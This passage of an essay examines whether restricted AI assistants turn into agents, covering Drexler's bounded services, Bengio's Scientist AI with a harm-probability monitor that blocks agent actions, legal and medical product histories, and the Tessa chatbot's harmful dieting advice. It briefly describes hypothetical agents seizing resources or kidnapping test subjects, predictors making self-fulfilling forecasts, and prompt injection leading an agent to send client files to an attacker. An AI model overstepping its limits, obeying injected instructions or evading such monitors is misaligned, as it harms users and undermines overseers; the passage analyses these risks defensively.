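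Most of the pressure to turn a tool into an agent comes from people who want it to do more. Patients who learn that their tablets are running low will ask why the assistant can't order more. The hospital could start with a button that fills in the order form, then let the assistant submit it if the patient confirms, and later drop the confirmation for routine drugs. Each change saves somebody time. One commenter on Armstrong's post asked how anyone would prevent this when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

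Restricting the documents an assistant can use does not prevent harmful actions. The assistant could take every fact from an approved leaflet and still send an order to the wrong patient. An assistant that chooses a long series of searches is technically behaving like an agent, but if it can only read leaflets, the worst result is a bad answer. A hospital should therefore pay more attention to what the system can change than to how many steps it takes.

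### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's reply to the whole argument is that the economy doesn't need one general agent, because many bounded services could do the same work. One system would translate, another would design circuits and another would check the designs. Developing new services would itself be an increasingly automated service, so together the services could eventually do anything a general agent could.

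Critics worry, for example, that an extremely capable agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody organises cancer research as a single task. Separate systems could propose experiments, run them, analyse the data and review the costs, while people allocate the money and approve trials. Developers could test each part separately and have independent systems criticise its work.

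This model includes agents such as self-driving cars, whose job ends at the destination. Drexler considers it unnecessary to build an agent that both has open-ended goals and improves itself.

The main criticism is that he wrote just before general models changed the economics. Suppose a separate system for each job costs €10 million, while a general model costs €100 million plus €1 million to adapt it to each job. The general model is cheaper for $n$ jobs when

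$$100+n<10n,$$

which is true from 12 jobs upwards. Companies have mostly taken that route, so today's bounded services often share a broad model. Drexler had argued that a system can have wide knowledge and still keep safely to one task, so this doesn't refute his safety argument. But it means that the safety has to come from limits on tasks and actions, because the model underneath is no longer narrow.

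He also admits that a world full of such services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that someone probably would build them unless others actively prevented it. One of his examples is an agent whose only instruction is to make as much money as possible.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system that is very capable but has no goals. One part of this "Scientist AI" would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. They compare it to an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world rather than change it.

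Even a pure predictor can influence events. If it forecasts the winner of an election, the forecast may change how people vote, and a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the training objective independent of what happens in the real world and asking the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect.

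The predictor could supervise other companies' agents. Before an agent takes an action $a$, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,\text{context})>\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest risk people are willing to accept. If a hospital set $\tau$ at 0.1% and the predictor put the risk of reordering a sedative at 2%, the order would not go through. Bengio and colleagues also list simpler ways to limit an agent, such as narrowing its knowledge, reducing the actions available to it and shortening the period over which it can plan.

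*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, makes two serious criticisms. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might accurately describe a series of steps that includes building an agent, which is close to Armstrong's argument. And a scientist who can't run experiments will fall behind one who can, because observation alone often can't distinguish a cause from a coincidence. A commenter replied that the system could still use some causal assumptions, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that this would make it an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. That seems too harsh, since Bengio and colleagues intend the system to design experiments for people to carry out, though it would still be slower than a system that could run them itself.

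*Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"* criticizes an earlier version of the idea, arguing that a system without goals can do a lot of harm when people with bad goals use it. Bengio agrees, and told Wiblin that his guarantees cover what an AI might do of its own accord but not what people might use it for.

In the same interview he described how his plans had changed. Since the world wants agents, he now intends to build one from the honest predictor by asking which action is most likely to satisfy both the user's goal and a safety goal:

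$$a^*=\arg\max_a P(\text{both goals met}\mid a,\text{context}).$$

This design keeps Karnofsky's first step and restores execution. Bengio believes the same mathematics can guarantee the safety of the agent, though he had not yet published it. Bengio is the most prominent supporter of non-agentic AI, and he has concluded that a tool alone won't meet the demand. That is strong evidence for Gwern's view of the market, whatever the merits of the design.

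His organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, but a full-scale version of Scientist AI would cost billions. Critics cited in the written introduction to Wiblin's interview argue that the leading companies are advancing so quickly that the system may arrive too late to matter.

### Microsoft's domain-specific systems

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, made a similar case in November 2025 when he proposed what he called humanist superintelligence. He wanted very capable systems built for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and kept within set limits, rather than one highly autonomous system with unlimited scope. Unlike Bengio's laboratory, Microsoft can pay for the necessary computing and already has customers.

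Like other narrow products, though, such a system would be limited in subject but not necessarily in skills or actions. Microsoft also has the same commercial incentives as its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Microsoft's developer conference that year was devoted to the new "age of AI agents".

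## What has happened to restricted products

Some restricted assistants have been on sale long enough to provide evidence about the prediction that tools become agents. Lexis+ AI, one of the legal tools in the Stanford study, went on general sale in the United States in October 2023. In February 2026 LexisNexis replaced it with a product that carries out legal tasks in several steps.

Products like this can gain wider sources or more autonomy, and the two changes are easy to confuse. If the hospital let its leaflet assistant search the whole web, the assistant would have wider sources but would still be a tool. Letting it reorder tablets without asking anyone would give it more autonomy, even if it still used only the leaflets. Gwern's argument is mainly a prediction about autonomy.

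### Five product histories

The table shows how five prominent products started and what their makers added. Most of the dates for the commercial products come from the companies' announcements.

| Product | First version | Wider sources | More steps or actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, now Lexis+ with Protégé | October 2023: answers and drafts based on LexisNexis's legal content | August 2025: separate open-web mode. December 2025: legal content, web and customers' files in one answer | January 2025: completes tasks and reviews its own work. May 2026: plans a task and carries it out |
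| CoCounsel | March 2023: seven separate skills | Early 2024: Westlaw and Practical Law. August 2026: direct links to law firms' document systems | August 2025: multi-step research. August 2026: plans and carries out longer legal tasks |
| NotebookLM, now Gemini Notebook | July 2023: answers only from the user's documents | November 2025: browses the web for sources the user can add | November 2025: plans its own web research. June 2026: writes and runs code |
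| OpenEvidence | Answers doctors' questions from medical literature | August 2025: conversations with patients. September 2026: a cancer knowledge base | July 2025: research agent. August 2025: drafts clinical notes. March 2026: suggests billing codes |
| GOV.UK Chat | 2023: answers from the British government's website | None in the 2023 and 2024 trials | January 2026: government announces a separate agent for jobseekers |

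When LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI, it promised answers grounded in its own legal content, but customers could also upload documents and have the assistant draft contract clauses. The company then added autonomy before it widened the sources. Its Protégé assistant, available in the United States from January 2025, could complete tasks based on a user's goals and look for ways to improve its own work, according to Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis launches agentic AI assistant Protégé in the UK*.

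LexisNexis added the open web later that year. In LawNext's *LexisNexis Introduces Protégé General AI and Expands Agentic AI Leadership* (2025), Sean Fitzpatrick, the company's regional chief executive, said that customers had asked for safe access to general-purpose models. At first this was a separate mode. By December, the source limit built into the 2023 product had become a setting: users could base an answer on LexisNexis's legal content, the web, their own files or any combination (LexisNexis, 2025). In October 2026 the company put its services behind a single prompt box, where lawyers can select the sources or let the software coordinate them (Legal Futures, *As lawyers face AI switching overload*, 2026).

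CoCounsel, by contrast, gained autonomy but kept its source limit. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, launched it with seven skills that lawyers used one at a time (LawNext, *Casetext Launches Co-Counsel, Its OpenAI-Based Legal Assistant*, 2023). In August 2025, Thomson Reuters added Deep Research, which plans a legal research project, carries it out and writes a report with citations (Thomson Reuters, 2025). The reports are still based on Westlaw and Practical Law.

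Thomson Reuters has since rebuilt all of CoCounsel with Anthropic's software for building agents. Lawyers can now describe the result they want and let the system work out the steps, according to Thomson Reuters' *From capability to confidence*. Firms can also connect CoCounsel to their document systems, where it can "access and act on firm content directly" (Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — August 2026 Releases* (2026)).

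NotebookLM began with the strictest source limit of the commercial products. Martin and Johnson (2023) wrote in *Introducing NotebookLM* that the model had access only to source material the user had chosen to upload. NotebookLM can now also search for sources itself. *NotebookLM adds Deep Research and support for more source types* (Agrawal and Wang, 2025) describes a feature that browses hundreds of websites and writes a report, which users can add to the notebook along with its sources.

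Users still decide what goes into the notebook, but they may now be approving documents they haven't read. An AI system also wrote the report, so it may misstate a web page. If the user adds the report to the notebook, a later answer can repeat the mistake while citing the report accurately.

In June 2026 Google gave each NotebookLM notebook a cloud computer on which the assistant can write and run code. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026), in *Do better research with NotebookLM*, report that the new version beat the old one in just over 65% of Google's own comparisons, averaged over five measures, and in 78.2% for web research. These figures measure preferences rather than error rates, but they suggest why a company would want to widen a product's sources. Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook in July, and Constantin (2026), in *Google renames NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook*, reports that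 notebooks are also coming to Google's AI search.

OpenEvidence has added features quickly, though not all of them make it more of an agent. In July 2025 it released DeepConsult, which it called the first AI agent built for physicians (OpenEvidence, 2025). Its later Visits feature transcribes appointments, drafts clinical notes and adds relevant evidence to them. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature, expands hospital footprint with Cedars-Sinai tie-up* also lists billing-code suggestions, a voice mode and a phone dialer. The dialer, for example, makes the app more useful to doctors without giving the AI more control.

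The British government's history fits the prediction least well. GOV.UK Chat answered from published government guidance in its 2023 pilot and again in a trial for up to 15,000 business users that began in November 2024. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an agent that would guide people through public services, starting with jobseekers. It announced the agent as a separate project from GOV.UK Chat, so the chatbot itself was not necessarily becoming an agent.

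### Which safety benefits survive

| Benefit of the original restriction | After adding the open web | After adding autonomy with the same sources |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable websites stay out of the answers | Mostly lost | Kept |
| An auditor can inspect the corpus | Lost for web answers | Kept |
| Software can block links to invented documents | Kept, if it links only to pages it has retrieved | Kept |
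| A person sees each result before the next step | Kept | Lost |
| The assistant can't change anything outside the conversation | Kept | Kept for research, lost if it can edit records or place orders |

Deep Research keeps most of the benefits of a vetted corpus. It can't base a report on a hoax site, because Westlaw contains none. It could still make the mistakes that the Stanford researchers found within legal databases, such as following an overruled case, and an early mistake can affect more of the work in a longer task. If the system misunderstands the legal question in its first search, it may spend the next 20 searches answering the wrong question, whereas a lawyer running the searches one at a time might notice the mistake after the first.

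Autonomy also produces more work than people can check. Thomson Reuters (2026) offers a feature that reviews up to 10,000 documents and answers up to 100 questions, with the results in a table. A table at both limits would contain

$$10{,}000\times 100=1{,}000{,}000$$

answers. At ten seconds each, a lawyer would need almost 2,800 hours to check them, which is well over a year of full-time work. Checking a sample would give a good estimate of the error rate, but it probably wouldn't find the one contract with an unusual clause.

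The companies have responded by automating some of the checking as well. In May 2026, LexisNexis (2026) introduced a feature that flags citations it can't match to a real authority. By October, the feature also helped lawyers assess quotations and whether a case supported the point they cited it for. These later checks address errors much closer to those in *Farris*, where the cases were real but the quotations were false. A law firm should still ask how often the checker misses a bad quotation.

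Giving an assistant both wider sources and more autonomy is more dangerous than giving it either alone. Someone can hide instructions to an AI model in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. If an assistant that only displays text follows the hidden instructions, it gives a bad answer. An assistant that can also open clients' files and send messages might send the files to the attacker. An agent that reads only Westlaw is much less exposed, since an attacker would have to get the instructions into a published judgment or an editor's note. Connecting it to a firm's own documents brings back some of this risk, because those documents include files sent by opponents and strangers.

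### Tessa

An upgrade can also remove a safety limit without giving the assistant web access or any new actions. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that took people through a programme on body image, using replies researchers had written in advance. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used the chatbot became less concerned about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

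In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted about a conversation in which Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. A psychologist who then tried the chatbot got similar advice. The charity took Tessa offline within days, shortly before it was due to close its human helpline.

Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had upgraded its system the year before. Its chief executive told NPR that the upgrade included a generative AI question-and-answer feature and that the charity's contract covered the change. The charity's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have approved it.

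Tessa still discussed the same subject and only displayed text, but it was no longer restricted to replies written by a person. The trial provided good evidence about the old chatbot but very little about the new one, even though both had the same name and served the same people.

Restricting the new version to good medical sources might not have prevented the harm. Cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day was common weight-loss advice that a respectable health website could easily have included. The advice was dangerous because of who was asking, and the researchers had taken that into account when they wrote the original replies.

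The hospital could face the same problem if its supplier upgraded the leaflet assistant. It would need a contract requiring notice of any change to how the assistant writes its answers, and would have to repeat its safety tests before patients used the new version.

### Professional duties

Several factors discourage autonomy, and in law the most important are probably professional duties. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued guidance in June 2026 on supervising AI work. Under its code of conduct, solicitors who supervise others are accountable for the work and must supervise it effectively. The American court in *Farris* took much the same view of a lawyer who had left staff to supervise the AI.

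These duties give firms a reason to keep a lawyer's approval at the end of a task, but they don't stop the software from taking 50 steps first. Thomson Reuters designed its new brief-writing feature roughly this way. The system proposes facts, arguments and authorities, while the lawyer decides on the strategy and approves the result.

A regulator has also allowed a firm to use AI for more than answering questions. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The AI handles only this kind of claim and works under named solicitors. The regulator said that the system would need the client's approval for each step and, because of the risk of hallucination, could not propose case law.

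### Intended purpose and clinical software

The EU's AI Act regulates a system largely according to its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider sets out in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. A system intended to help judges research and interpret the law counts as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Thomson Reuters now offers American courts a version of CoCounsel with a neutral default and a set of tasks for judges. If it sold that version to courts in the EU, it would probably take on duties that it would not have for a version for law firms.

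The Act also exempts some systems in the high-risk areas if they pose no significant risk and do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. This gives companies a reason to keep a product narrow, though the incentive will be weaker until the duties apply. They were due in August 2026 for systems like these, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

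A stated purpose doesn't limit what the underlying general model can do. But a customer who changes the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can count as its provider under the Act and take on the provider's duties. This discourages misuse, at least by organisations that a regulator can find.

American law gives makers of clinical software a more specific reason to offer only advice. Under a 2016 statute, some software that supports doctors' decisions does not count as a medical device. To qualify, it must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must give its recommendations to health professionals and let them review the basis for each one so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. An assistant that cites medical papers and is open only to verified professionals fits these conditions fairly well. Software that changed a prescription by itself would not qualify,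 and neither would an assistant for patients, even if it drew on good patient leaflets.

The Food and Drug Administration relaxed its reading of this law in January 2026. It would generally not enforce the device rules, it said, against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Companies can therefore offer more direct advice, but doctors must still be able to check it.

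The exemption also allows a product to spread into the rest of a doctor's work. Sutter Health (2026), a Californian hospital group, announced in February that it would put OpenEvidence inside its electronic patient records. Doctors will see more of its advice where they write orders, which could make them more likely to follow it, even if they still enter every order themselves.

### Liability and paying customers

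Air Canada had to pay only a small sum for its chatbot's mistake, but liability should matter more when an assistant can injure someone. New EU rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. People injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The maker can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update, so an upgrade like Tessa's would create a legal risk for the maker as well as a medical risk for users.

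This should make companies more careful about giving an assistant new powers, but it doesn't necessarily favour narrow products. A company might buy insurance, or decide that an agent with good records and a human signature is easier to defend than a simple chatbot whose answers nobody checks.

Customers want products that are broader in their sources but stricter in their checking. LexisNexis says it held user studies and focus groups with more than 7,000 legal professionals in 2026, who complained about moving between AI systems and repeatedly checking citations. This is hardly neutral research, because LexisNexis was about to sell them a product meant to fix both problems. But the complaints are believable, since a single product that did both would save them time.

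The same companies also sell tighter limits to customers who want them. CoCounsel now has a "Verbatim" option for lawyers that returns the exact words of a contract instead of a summary, which is a stricter source limit than it had at launch. OpenEvidence has made its oncology agent more specialised by adding a knowledge base from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital (Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*).

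Customers may find it harder to keep an old product than to buy restrictions on a new one. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal* (2026) reports that customers could switch back to the previous version at any time during early access to the rebuilt CoCounsel, but Thomson Reuters promised this only for that period. A firm that prefers the older, more limited product may eventually have to accept the agent and turn off the features it doesn't want. Someone can turn them back on later, perhaps without telling the people who approved the purchase.

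### How well the record supports the prediction

All four commercial products have gained new sources and now take more steps on their own than they did at launch. The companies give roughly the reasons you would expect from Gwern's argument, which are that customers want finished work and rivals are offering it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence releases AI-integrated dialer feature to expand its reach with clinicians* notes that OpenEvidence's expansion puts it into more direct competition with other healthcare AI companies.

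But four products can't establish a general rule. Suppose they were a random sample of all restricted assistants, and a share $p$ of all such assistants had become more autonomous. The chance of finding the change in all four would be $p^4$. That chance is at least 5% whenever

$$p\geq 0.05^{1/4}\approx 0.47,$$

so even a random sample would be compatible with fewer than half of restricted assistants having changed. And this sample is far from random. It consists of well-known products from companies that can afford to rebuild them every year or two. A small museum's chatbot that has answered the same questions since 2023 would never appear in a list like this, and nor would many products that closed.

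The four histories aren't independent either. Thomson Reuters built its new version with Anthropic's agent software, LexisNexis uses skills powered by Anthropic, and Google used its own agent system for NotebookLM. A few AI companies made their general models better at long tasks, and products built on those models gained the same ability at about the same time. Tools can still become agents this way, but it depends more on what their suppliers decide to build than on competition between restricted products.

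Marketing probably also exaggerates the change. Legal companies advertised answers without hallucinations in 2023 and advertise agents in 2026. LexisNexis' *General Availability of Lexis+ with Protégé Sets New Standard* (2026) describes workflows that a firm can design in advance and run repeatedly. Some of these may be closer to elaborate templates than to systems that choose their own actions.

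These five histories are therefore good evidence that successful tools come to do more work between human decisions, but much weaker evidence that people give up the final decision. Most of the added features produce research, drafts, analysis or suggestions, which a lawyer or doctor can still reject. None of the histories includes an assistant that files a brief in court or prescribes a drug without a person's approval.
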